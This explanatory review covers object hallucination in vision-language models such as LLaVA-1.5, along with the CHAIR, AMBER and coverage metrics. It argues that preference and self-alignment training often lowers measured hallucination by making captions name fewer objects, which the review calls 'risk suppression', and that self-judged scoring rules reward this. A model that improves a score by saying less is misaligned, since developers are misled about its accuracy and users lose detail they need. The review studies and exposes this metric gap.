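# Hallucination Reduction Through Shorter and Less Detailed Image Descriptions

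## How can a model hallucinate less without seeing better?

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as an instruction to describe the image, and writes text in reply. Its descriptions often mention things that are not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination. A standard remedy is to train the model to favour descriptions with fewer of these errors. In the cheapest version of this training, the model writes several descriptions, evaluates them itself and learns from the result.

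Models that go through this training invent fewer objects, but a description can also have fewer invented objects because it mentions fewer objects overall. For example, a caption that mentions only the dog cannot be wrong about the frisbee. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested four publicly released models that had been through similar preference training, and all four named fewer kinds of object as well as fewer false ones. The following sections examine how much of the improvement comes from seeing better and how much from saying less.

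### One token at a time

Most of the evidence concerns LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model has three parts. An image encoder, CLIP, turns a 336-by-336-pixel image into a list of vectors. A small connector network converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters, then writes the text.

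The model writes a description one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At step *i*, it computes a probability p(zᵢ | s₍<ᵢ₎, x) for every token zᵢ in its vocabulary, where x is the image and the instruction and s₍<ᵢ₎ is the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token to add to the text (greedy decoding picks the most probable), and the model repeats the computation. The description ends when the rule picks an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

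The model's earlier words become part of the input for later ones, along with the image. The model stops by choosing an end token, and training can raise or lower the probability of that choice. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) tested what changes that probability in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model became more likely to stop when they blurred the image with noise, and less likely to stop when they attached a second, unrelated image or hid the first 30 tokens of the description. They interpret this to mean that the model compares the text so far with what it can make out in the image, and tends to stop once the two match.

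*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that the captioning programs of the time that hallucinated more also tended to make errors driven by language priors, or expectations about which words go together. The same thing happens in newer models. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a skier on a slope, to which InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023, added a snowboarder, cheering spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift. All of these are typical of a ski resort, but none was in the photograph. One likely reason, given in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), is that the language model learns from text alone before it is connected to an image encoder, and so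 relies on remembered text over the picture.

Counting such errors requires knowing what is in the picture. Most experiments rely on COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe in *Microsoft COCO*. Eight paid workers looked at each photograph and marked which of the listed kinds of object it contained, and others traced the outline of every instance. An average photograph contains 3.5 of these kinds and 7.7 separate objects, and comes with five short captions written by people.

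The list is short, though, with only 80 categories in the 2014 release. It has no entry for grass or sky, and the team left out hats, shoes, windows, doors and mirrors, among others, because they were too numerous or too ambiguous to outline. A count that uses only these categories doesn't change when a caption mentions a mirror, whether the mirror is real or invented. A typical photograph contains 3.5 of the categories, so a caption that omits one loses more than a quarter of what can be counted.

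### Why longer descriptions contain more errors

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared hallucinated with real objects in the output of vision-language models and found three differences. Hallucinated objects more often belonged to groups that occur together in descriptions, such as grass and sky. The model had usually given them a lower probability when generating them, and they clustered towards the end of the text. The researchers suggest that they cluster there because early sentences stay close to the image, while later ones build on the mistakes and uncertainties in the early ones.

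*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) questions whether length itself causes the errors. The researchers ran LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other open models on 500 COCO photographs and changed the context instead of the length. In one test they cropped each image to about a third of its area, and in another they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. If errors simply accumulated with the word count, there would be little reason for them to appear earlier. The result makes more sense if the model runs out of things it can recognise before it finishes the description, and then fills the gap with what usually appears in such scenes. Zheng and colleagues also gave each image five different prompts. Only about 30 percent of the hallucinated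 objects appeared under just one prompt and the rest recurred under at least two, so the inventions are habitual and closely tied to the kind of scene.

Objects mentioned later in a caption are also harder to see. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) reports that across 500 images, the objects a model mentions get steadily smaller as the caption goes on. The paper separates this from the observation that longer captions contain more mistakes, which would be true even if every statement carried the same risk. Here the risk per statement seems to rise as well.

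Models keep describing an image beyond what they can see partly because of their training data. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's detailed training descriptions from COCO's captions and object positions, given as text, without access to the photographs. Those descriptions can include things too small for a 336-pixel encoder to pick out. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model trained on enough detail beyond its resolution learns to hallucinate. Yue and colleagues point to a second effect of the same data. Wherever a training description continues, the standard training objective lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token, even if the model has already described everything it can make out.

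### Training on preferences

Preference training works with pairs. For one image and one instruction there are two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to these choices and then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

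$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here x is the image with its instruction, y_w is the preferred response, and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction shows how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, 𝔼 is the average over all pairs, and β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its reference.

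At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training shifts the balance by 10 units of log-probability in favour of the preferred response, the loss for that pair drops to about 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

Nothing in the formula refers to what the image contains. Training strengthens whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, which may be the absence of invented objects. If the preferred responses also tend to be shorter or to name fewer things, the model can learn that too.

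The judge may be a person, a stronger model, or the model being trained. The last case is self-alignment, which trains a model on preferences it produced or judged itself. This saves the cost of human annotators and avoids a weakness of ready-made preference pairs, which, as Amirloo and colleagues point out, mostly come from other models and do not change as the model being trained changes.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, built a typical version of the loop on LLaVA-1.5. The model writes several candidate descriptions for each of about 13,000 prompts with images. In this method, each candidate's score combines the probability the model gave to its own sentences with a CLIP measure of how well they fit the image. The best and worst candidates for each prompt form a pair, and DPO trains the model on all the pairs. The trained model then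 writes new candidates for the same images and serves as the new reference model. The team ran three of these cycles, called rounds. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 48.8 percent before this training (the base model) to 21.0 percent afterwards (the aligned model).

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that OSCAR, a more recent loop, lowered the same share for LLaVA-1.5-7B on another benchmark from 49.0 percent before training to 32.0 percent after the first round, 28.6 percent after the second and 27.6 percent after the third. About four fifths of the improvement came in the first round.

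*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for how a judge with the same vision as the writer can help reduce hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 included a potted plant in its description of a living room, yet answered "No" when asked directly whether the image contained one. In a manual check of 100 such short questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's "No" answers about whether an object was present were right 94 percent of the time. The check is small, but it suggests that the model often has the information to reject an object it has just written down. Training can use that information without improving the model's vision.

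### Three ways for the rate to fall

A hallucination rate can fall in at least three ways. First, the model may recognise more of what is in the image. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that hallucination fell markedly when they raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels.

A model may also hallucinate less, without seeing any better, by leaving out objects to which it assigns low probability. Hallucinated objects tend to be among these, so this removes more false objects than leaving out the same number at random. This can improve the caption for readers, but it also removes low-probability objects that are really in the image, often small or half-hidden ones.

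The remaining possibility is that the model names fewer objects overall, regardless of which are doubtful. Even this reduces the share of descriptions that contain an error. If every object had a 10 percent chance of being false, 65 percent of descriptions with ten objects would contain at least one error, but only 41 percent of descriptions with five. The share of *objects* that are false would stay at 10 percent. In practice that share also falls when the model stops sooner, because objects named later in a description are more likely to be false.

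Yue and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of stopping earlier. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B a little further on data it had already learned from, and changed only the treatment of the end-of-sequence token, so that training no longer discouraged the model from ending its text. Captions became about a quarter shorter. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 50.0 to 36.8 percent, and coverage, the share of the objects annotated in the image that the caption names, fell from 77.1 to 74.3 percent. Hallucination fell much more than coverage, although nothing in the change was meant to improve the model's vision. A model can also name fewer objects without writing less. Lee's aligned models still wrote long captions, but filled them with further remarks about objects they had already mentioned.

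A hypothetical example shows the measurement problem. Suppose a set of images contains 100 annotated objects in total, and a base model names 80 of them plus 20 objects that are not there.

| | Real objects named | False objects named | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Better recognition | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Doubtful objects dropped | 72 | 8 | 10% | 72% |
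| Fewer objects across the board | 54 | 6 | 10% | 54% |

The hallucination rate is the same in the last three rows. It depends only on what the model wrote, not on what it left out, so readers can't distinguish the three cases from the rate alone. Coverage helps, although a single training run may well combine all three. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use the term "risk suppression" for reducing false claims by committing to less rather than by grounding descriptions better in the image. They add that the term describes a pattern in the scores, not a mechanism inside the model.

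### How far results on LLaVA-1.5 carry

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is far behind current systems. Researchers keep using it because its weights and training data are public, and because several teams have released aligned versions of the same base model that can be compared directly. As a result, much of the controlled evidence comes from one small model with coarse vision, tested on the same collection of photographs that supplied part of its training data. Lee lists the single base model as a limitation of the study, and Fazli and colleagues, who tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each, warn that larger or newer ones may respond differently.

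There is some reason to take the warning seriously. On AMBER, a benchmark that asks for descriptions of 1,004 images, Lee measured coverage of 51.8 percent for the unaligned LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that 7.5 percent of the objects it named were hallucinated. For the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B, also without any correction, *SAVAA* (2026) reports coverage of 73.6 percent and a similar hallucination rate of 7.7 percent. Yet 59.2 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions contained some hallucination, compared with the 36.4 percent that Han and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5. These figures come from separate papers, whose prompts and settings may differ, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above for a model that names more objects at the same risk per object. A newer model has more correct detail to lose, and a developer who looks only at the share of flawed descriptions has more reason to make it say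 less. Experiments on LLaVA-1.5 cannot show whether training strips detail from newer models to the same degree.

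## How do hallucination and coverage metrics reveal the trade-off?

Researchers need both a hallucination rate and coverage to tell whether a model's captions have become more accurate or only less detailed. Both metrics depend on how a program extracts objects from a caption and which objects it counts as present in the image.

### CHAIR and recall

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the most widely used measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), for the captioning programs of 2018. It has two variants:

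$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A program computes both metrics by matching words. It splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. Words that match no category do not affect either metric.

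The program counts an object as real if it appears either in COCO's object labels or in the captions that people wrote for the photograph. Each source fills gaps in the other. COCO has a category for dining tables but none for coffee tables, which people call tables in their captions. People also leave out many objects that the labels include. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source gave hallucination rates that were too high.

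One program in their study wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photograph with no bench. The matching step finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in the caption, so its CHAIRi is one in three, and CHAIRs counts it as a caption with a hallucination. A second program wrote nearly the same caption but left out the bench, saying only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both metrics.

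Neither variant changes when a caption leaves something out. Many studies therefore add recall, which is coverage measured on the CHAIR categories:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{annotated objects that the caption names}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes a coverage metric because reducing hallucination should not lead to missing content.

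### AMBER's four scores

The AMBER benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) included coverage from the start. Its images came from test sets and copyright-free sources because many models had already trained on the usual annotated collections. Annotators marked every visible object, including background such as carpet and floor. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate in each image.

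The model receives the instruction "Describe this image." A language toolkit extracts the nouns from its response, and the program keeps only those that appear somewhere in AMBER's annotations, which removes words such as "picture" and "side". Let R be the objects that remain, A the objects annotated in the image, and T the listed objects that a model would be likely to imagine. For a single response, the four scores are

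$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{Hal} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if CHAIR} \neq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R|}$$

The benchmark reports the average of each score over all images. Cover corresponds to recall and Hal to CHAIRs. Cog, short for cognition, measures how much the model's hallucinations resemble those a person might have. Definitions vary slightly between papers. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) divides by the size of T instead of R when calculating Cog, which gives a different score for the same response.

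AMBER's CHAIR also combines images differently from CHAIRi. CHAIRi adds up the mentions in all captions before dividing, while AMBER calculates a rate for each response and averages the rates. If one caption has one false object out of two and another has one out of ten, the pooled rate is 2 in 12, or 17 percent, but the average rate is 30 percent. Lee measured a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent on COCO photographs and an AMBER CHAIR of 7.5 percent for the same unaligned LLaVA-1.5-7B. These two values are not comparable because the images, vocabulary and formula all differ.

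Wang and colleagues say an ideal response keeps hallucination low without losing much coverage, but their summary metric, the AMBER Score, doesn't include Cover. It averages 1 − CHAIR with the model's F1 score on a separate set of yes/no questions. In their 2023 test of nine models, Qwen-VL came second despite having the lowest Cover, 49.4 percent, although its strong yes/no answers also helped.

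Some later papers don't report Cover. *PruneHal* (2025), which presents a method for reducing hallucination, reports CHAIR, Hal and Cog but omits Cover, the one score that would show a loss of detail. Leaving it out can hide a large loss. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A training method called REVERSE has the lowest Hal by a wide margin, 10.2 percent against 35.0 percent for the base model, but its Cover is 26.9 percent, about half of the base model's 51.7 percent.

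### Two captions of one kitchen

A hypothetical photograph of a kitchen shows how the scores interact. It has eight annotated objects: a person, a table, a chair, a cup, a bowl, a bottle, an oven and a refrigerator. Caption A names all of them except the bottle, and adds a knife, a spoon and a sink, which are not annotated. Caption B names only the person, the table, the oven and the refrigerator, and adds the sink.

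| | Object mentions | CHAIRi | Distinct-object hallucination rate | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 10 | 30% | 30% | 87.5% | 0.78 |
| Caption B | 5 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Caption B, with each real object mentioned three times | 13 | 7.7% | 20% | 50% | 0.62 |

Caption B scores better on CHAIRi, although it leaves out half of the kitchen. In the last row it names no new objects, yet its CHAIRi falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 13. Compagnoni and colleagues point out that CHAIRi counts every mention rather than each distinct object, so inventing the same object twice counts as two errors. Repeating a real object therefore lowers the share of errors.

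Lee therefore also reports a distinct-object hallucination rate, which counts each object once per caption:

$$H_u = \frac{\text{distinct named objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all distinct named objects}}$$

with both counts added up over all captions. Its complement, 1 − H_u, is the precision P of the caption, the share of its distinct objects that are real. F1 combines precision with recall R:

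$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This kind of average stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A caption that named only the refrigerator would contain no errors, but its F1 would be 0.22.

In the captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Lee's four aligned models generated for 500 COCO photographs, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeated a category already named in the same caption. On AMBER, the share was 49 to 54 percent. Of the 3,711 object mentions in the base model's captions, 534 were hallucinated, which gives a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent. The distinct-object rate for the same captions is higher, at 26.4 percent.

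The gap means that the model repeats real objects more often than invented ones. With about 3.2 distinct categories per caption, Lee's figures imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions each real category about 2.7 times and each invented one about 1.3 times. A caption that repeatedly mentions its main subject will therefore have a lower CHAIRi, even if it invents as many objects.

### Why rates per caption favour brevity

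CHAIRs and Hal record only whether a caption contains an error, so one false object counts the same as six. Naming fewer objects therefore lowers both scores even when each object is just as likely to be false.

This can reverse a ranking. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, had the highest Cover of the nine models, 67.1 percent, and the lowest CHAIR, 4.6 percent. Qwen-VL had a Cover of 49.4 percent and a CHAIR of 5.5 percent. Yet 30.7 percent of GPT-4V's responses contained a hallucination, against 23.6 percent of Qwen-VL's. A developer who looked only at Hal would have preferred Qwen-VL, even though it made more errors per object mentioned and described less. Hal is still useful to someone who has to discard every flawed caption, but it is a poor way to compare models whose captions differ in length.

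The same link appears among methods meant to reduce hallucination. Fazli and colleagues tested six that change how a model generates text without retraining it. In their example results, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B (a successor to LLaVA-1.5), CHAIRs correlated with recall (0.73) and Hal with Cover (0.70). Some of the methods made the model more verbose, which increased both coverage and hallucination. But two others, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on CHAIR while maintaining recall.

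### What missing annotations do

Both kinds of score assume that the annotations are complete. Suppose the knife and spoon in Caption A really are on the kitchen counter, but the annotators overlooked them. Caption A then names nine of the ten objects in the photograph and makes one error, so its true hallucination rate is 10 percent and its true coverage is 90 percent. Caption B's hallucination rate is 20 percent and its coverage is 40 percent. Caption A is better on both measures, but the incomplete annotations make it appear to hallucinate more.

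Missing labels therefore penalize detailed captions. When a caption names a real object that has no label, its hallucination rate rises and its coverage stays the same. The objects annotators overlook are likely to be small or marginal, and a brief caption would not mention them anyway. If training removes such objects from a model's captions, the measured hallucination rate falls even though the model was right to mention them.

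The matching program ignores objects outside its vocabulary, whether they are real or invented. AMBER's vocabulary includes background objects, but it too is limited to things its annotators marked in some image. *ALOHa* (2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model and scores each object in a caption by how likely it is to be a hallucination. This lets the program find more kinds of errors, but the result depends on the language model.

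Amirloo and colleagues checked several benchmarks by hand and found errors in both the reference answers and the grading. They reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in COCO photographs. In about 20 cases, the official answer was incorrect or open to dispute, such as whether a truck is also a car. In MMHALBench, GPT-4 grades a model's response against a reference answer and a short list of objects, without access to the image. It sometimes marked correct responses as hallucinations because they contained more detail than the reference. The team disagreed with 21 of the 96 grades they reviewed, and built a version that also gives GPT-4o the image.

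### Why a 2024 study added recall

In comparing ways to align LLaVA 1.6-7B (also called LLaVA-NeXT-7B), Amirloo and colleagues noted that a model can learn to hallucinate less by giving more concise and arguably less useful answers, and that papers often report CHAIR without recall. They also found CHAIR noisy, because whether a model improved depended heavily on which hallucinations the benchmark could detect. They therefore left CHAIR out of their main tables and reported recall next to the other hallucination benchmarks.

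Training on RLHF-V, a set of human corrections, raised the model's score on the MMHALBench version with images from 2.75 to 3.26, where higher is better. Training on POVID, a set in which GPT-4V had inserted mistakes into correct answers, raised it to only 3.07. RLHF-V therefore did better on hallucination, but recall fell from 68.1 to 64.3 percent with RLHF-V and rose to 73.5 percent with POVID. The model trained on RLHF-V also scored about ten points lower on a test of how helpful its open-ended answers are.

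Recall on its own is no better than CHAIR, since a model can raise recall by naming everything that might be in the image. One of the team's training variants, which used responses to noisy images as the rejected examples, raised recall to 76.1 percent, but its score on the hallucination benchmark fell from 2.75 to 2.45.

### Comparing models that say equally much

When one model hallucinates less and another covers more, their hallucination and coverage scores can leave it unclear which is better. Researchers have tried to settle this by holding the amount of description constant.

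Length is the simplest thing to hold constant. Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (2024), observed that the same model hallucinates to different degrees under different instructions because the instructions change the length of its descriptions. Averaging over several instructions does not remove this effect if one set of instructions leads to much longer descriptions than another. Their method, LeHaCE, fits a curve of hallucination against length for each model. Researchers can then compare models at any given length and use the slope of the curve to see how quickly hallucination increases as descriptions get longer.

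Comparing captions of equal length corrects for a model that stops sooner, and word counts need no annotations. But this comparison misses a model that writes just as much about fewer things. Lee's captions from RLAIF-V, an aligned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on feedback from open AI models, averaged 93 words and named 2.2 object categories, compared with 90 words and 3.2 categories for the base model. An equal-length comparison would treat RLAIF-V's lower hallucination rate entirely as an improvement, although it names about a third fewer kinds of object.

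*HallE-Control* (2023) tries to keep coverage, average caption length and the average number of objects similar when comparing models. Its evaluation, CCEval, reports all three together with the hallucination scores. GPT-4 extracts the objects from 100 captions and matches them to the annotated ones. If two models name the same number of distinct objects, the one that hallucinates fewer must also name more real ones. Keeping the number of objects equal therefore prevents a model from improving its hallucination rate just by leaving objects out.

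It is difficult to get models to name the same number of objects. HallE-Control relies mainly on prompting and does not strictly enforce the limits. Prompting worked for models whose training descriptions came from similar sources, but the paper notes that some models, such as BLIP-2, cannot produce detailed captions at all. In such cases CCEval shows that the comparison is uneven but does not correct it. CCEval also depends on GPT-4 to recognise and match objects, and its sample of 100 captions is small for detecting modest differences.

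F1 needs no matching because it combines precision and recall into one number, but it also fixes their relative weight. In the kitchen example, a caption that named five of the eight objects and made no errors would score 0.77, almost the same as Caption A with seven real objects and three false ones. Few readers would find the two captions equally good, and they would disagree about which is better. Rohrbach and colleagues cite MacLeod and colleagues (2017), who found that visually impaired people differ in whether they value coverage or correctness more in automatic captions.

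The result also depends on whether F1 counts repeated mentions of an object. Counting only distinct objects, Lee's F1 on COCO is 78.7 for RLAIF-V and 76.9 for the base model, a small difference that could be due to chance. If precision for the same captions comes from CHAIRi instead, which counts repeats, RLAIF-V scores about 80 and the base model about 83. The base model repeats real objects so often that its CHAIRi already looks low, so RLAIF-V has less precision to gain and its loss of recall matters more. On AMBER, Lee calls the combined score only a proxy for F1 because its precision and coverage use different units.

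Lee prefers to compare models' hallucination rates at equal coverage. This means raising the base model's probability of choosing the end-of-sequence token until its captions cover the same share of annotated objects as the aligned model's. The comparison therefore doesn't require deciding how many missing objects should count as much as one false one. On COCO, stopping earlier alone reproduced more than half of the drop in CHAIRi for three of the four aligned models.

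Two models with equal coverage may still name different objects, and some objects matter more to a reader than others. Lee found that at equal recall the aligned models' captions were still 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's and contained more object mentions, so repeated mentions can still lower their CHAIRi. The method also requires access to the base model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial systems. When a published table lists only scores, the distinct-object rate and recall are probably the most informative pair, because repeated mentions don't change either one.

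### Details that are not objects

All of these scores measure only objects. Shortening "two brown dogs asleep on a blue rug" to "dogs on a rug" doesn't change coverage, and getting a colour wrong doesn't change the hallucination rate. CHAIR also ignores the number of objects because it works with categories, so one mention of a person covers everyone in a crowd.

Object-based metrics can miss much of what changes between two captions, as an example from Compagnoni and colleagues shows. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a photograph of a woman painting a wall and invented a chair and two other people. CHAIR would count the chair as a hallucination but accept the extra people, because the woman already puts the category "person" in the picture. After alignment, the model no longer mentioned the chair or the extra people, but it also left out the couch and the green colour of the wall, and it added that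 the woman wears glasses. Of the last three changes, only the omission of the couch could affect recall, because colours are not objects and glasses are not among COCO's 80 categories.

AMBER annotates attributes and relations but uses those annotations only for yes/no questions. In the 2023 test, LLaVA-1.5 answered 72.0 percent of the attribute questions and 73.9 percent of the relation questions correctly, so its descriptions could also contain many attribute and relation errors. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) checks statements that link two objects through a relation. Its opening example is a train station that an earlier LLaVA model described as busy, apparently because it recognised a station with several people in it. That description would be wrong even if every object it mentioned were in the image.

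## Why can self-generated feedback reward saying less?

A model that trains on its own captions needs a rule for picking the better caption in each pair. RLAIF-V, Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), OSCAR and CHAIR-DPO score captions differently, but none of their scores measures how much of the image a caption covers. Omitting an object can therefore leave the score unchanged or even improve it.

### Counting the claims a judge rejects

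Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, score a caption by counting its mistakes. The model in training first writes several captions for the same image and prompt. Only the random seed changes, so the captions should differ more in content than in style. A language model splits each caption into short factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and another rewrites each claim as a yes/no question. A vision-language model, the judge, then answers the questions. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". If it rejects n_rej claims, the caption's score is

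$$S = -\,n_{\text{rej}}$$

Two captions with different scores can form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.

Suppose one caption makes 10 claims and 2 are wrong, while another makes 5 claims and 1 is wrong. Both are 80 percent accurate. If the judge catches every error, the scores are −2 and −1, so training favours the second caption even though it contains four correct claims and the first contains eight.

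If the judge rejects each claim with probability q, a caption with m claims has an expected score of −qm. An additional claim can lower the score but never raise it. If q is 20 percent and claims are independent, a caption with five claims scores higher than one with ten about four times out of five when their scores differ.

Scoring by the share of rejected claims would make the two captions tie. *RLAIF-V* tests this alternative in its supplement and finds that it works worse. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7 percent of the pairs chosen by counting and 83.3 percent of those chosen by share. On Object HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions of COCO photographs, 13.3 percent of responses contained hallucinations after training on counts, compared with 27.1 percent after training on shares. However, the comparison doesn't include coverage. Counting may pick out errors more reliably, but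 part of its advantage could also come from favouring captions that claim less.

### Equal length, fewer objects

Before training, Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short, to keep the model from learning to prefer short captions. This brings the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses to within one word of each other. Individual pairs can still differ by more, but the dataset as a whole is unlikely to teach the model that shorter is better.

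The number of words says little about the number of objects, though. Consider two sentences about a kitchen:

- "A cup, a bowl, a spoon and a bottle stand on the table beside the sink."
- "A table stands in the middle of the room and gives the kitchen a cosy feel."

Both have 16 words, but the first names six objects from COCO's list and the second names only one. The second is also less likely to be rejected, partly because RLAIF-V leaves out opinions when it splits a caption into claims, so the judge never checks whether the kitchen feels cosy. A model can therefore keep a caption long by filling it with such remarks, without risking a lower score.

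This would explain why RLAIF-V's captions in Lee's measurements were slightly longer than the base model's but named fewer kinds of object. The explanation is still an inference, because Lee measured the finished model, not the pairs it was trained on, and makes no claim about what caused the loss. Counting the real objects in the preferred and rejected captions would test it directly.

### A larger judge and a self-judge

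Only one of the two main RLAIF-V models is self-aligned. The 7B model starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B and learns from the judgements of LLaVA-NeXT 34B, a larger model. The 12B model starts from OmniLMM 12B, which is also its own judge. Both went through four rounds of DPO, each with new captions for 4,000 prompts.

On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 54.5 to 10.5 percent for the 7B model, which was trained with outside feedback, and from 19.4 to 4.5 percent for the 12B model, which was trained with its own. The scoring rule evidently works with self-generated feedback too, at least when the base model is already fairly accurate. But Lee measured coverage only for the 7B model, so the loss of detail in that study occurred with outside feedback.

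A weaker judge could worsen the loss of detail. When a caption correctly mentions a barely visible spoon, a judge that can't detect it may reject the claim and deduct a point. If a judge wrongly rejects one real object in ten, naming ten more real objects lowers the score by one point on average. A model judging its own captions probably misses many of the same small objects it has trouble identifying when it writes them, so training would discourage it from mentioning those objects.

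Yu and colleagues tested a weaker judge on LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing LLaVA-NeXT 34B with OmniLMM 12B. The judge's agreement with human evaluators fell from 96.7 to 90.0 percent, and the share of the trained model's responses that contained hallucinations rose from 20.6 to 33.0 percent. The quality of the judge therefore affects the result, but these figures don't show whether the weaker judge also made the captions less complete.

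### Adding up sentence scores

CSR, the loop that Zhou and colleagues built on LLaVA-1.5, scores captions one sentence at a time. The first part of a sentence's score is the probability that the model gave to the whole sentence. For a sentence s with tokens r₁ to r_N, and an image and prompt x, it is

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{o=1}^{N} P(r_o \mid x, r_{<o})$$

The second part comes from CLIP, which turns the image v and the sentence into vectors, F_I(v) and F_T(s), and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

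$$R_I(s) = \max\bigl(100 \cdot \cos(F_I(v), F_T(s)),\, 0\bigr)$$

A weight λ combines the two parts, and the score of a caption y is the sum over its sentences:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s) \qquad R(y) = \sum_{s \in y} R(s)$$

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer sentences lower scores, because each added token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a sentence of 15 tokens scores 0.035 and one of 30 tokens scores 0.001. Object names to which the model assigns a low probability reduce the product further. On its own, this part of the score favours short sentences made up of probable words.

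The sum over sentences has the opposite effect. Neither part of the score can be negative, so each additional sentence keeps the total the same or raises it. A longer caption can therefore score higher even if each sentence fits the image less well. At the weight Zhou and colleagues used (λ = 0.9), four sentences with a CLIP similarity of 0.25 each contribute about 90 points, while six sentences with a similarity of only 0.20 each contribute 108.

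The two parts are also on very different scales. With λ at 0.9, the model's own probability adds at most 0.1 point per sentence, which is about the effect of a 0.001 change in the CLIP similarity. If the formulas are taken literally, CSR's feedback depends mostly on CLIP scores and the number of sentences.

Lee's measurements don't fit that prediction. CSR's captions averaged 75 words, compared with 90 for the unaligned LLaVA-1.5-7B. One reason may be how CSR builds its candidates. It writes several possible next sentences, keeps those with the highest and lowest scores, and continues from both groups. At each step it compares captions with the same number of sentences, so the sum doesn't favor longer ones until the end, and then only if the finished candidates have different numbers of sentences.

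CLIP may also score some subjects higher than others. It compares each sentence with the whole photograph, so a sentence about the main subject will probably match better than one about a cup in the corner. A caption could then score well by returning to the main subject in every sentence. CSR's rule could plausibly lead to captions with fewer kinds of object in this way, but the formulas alone don't establish that it does.

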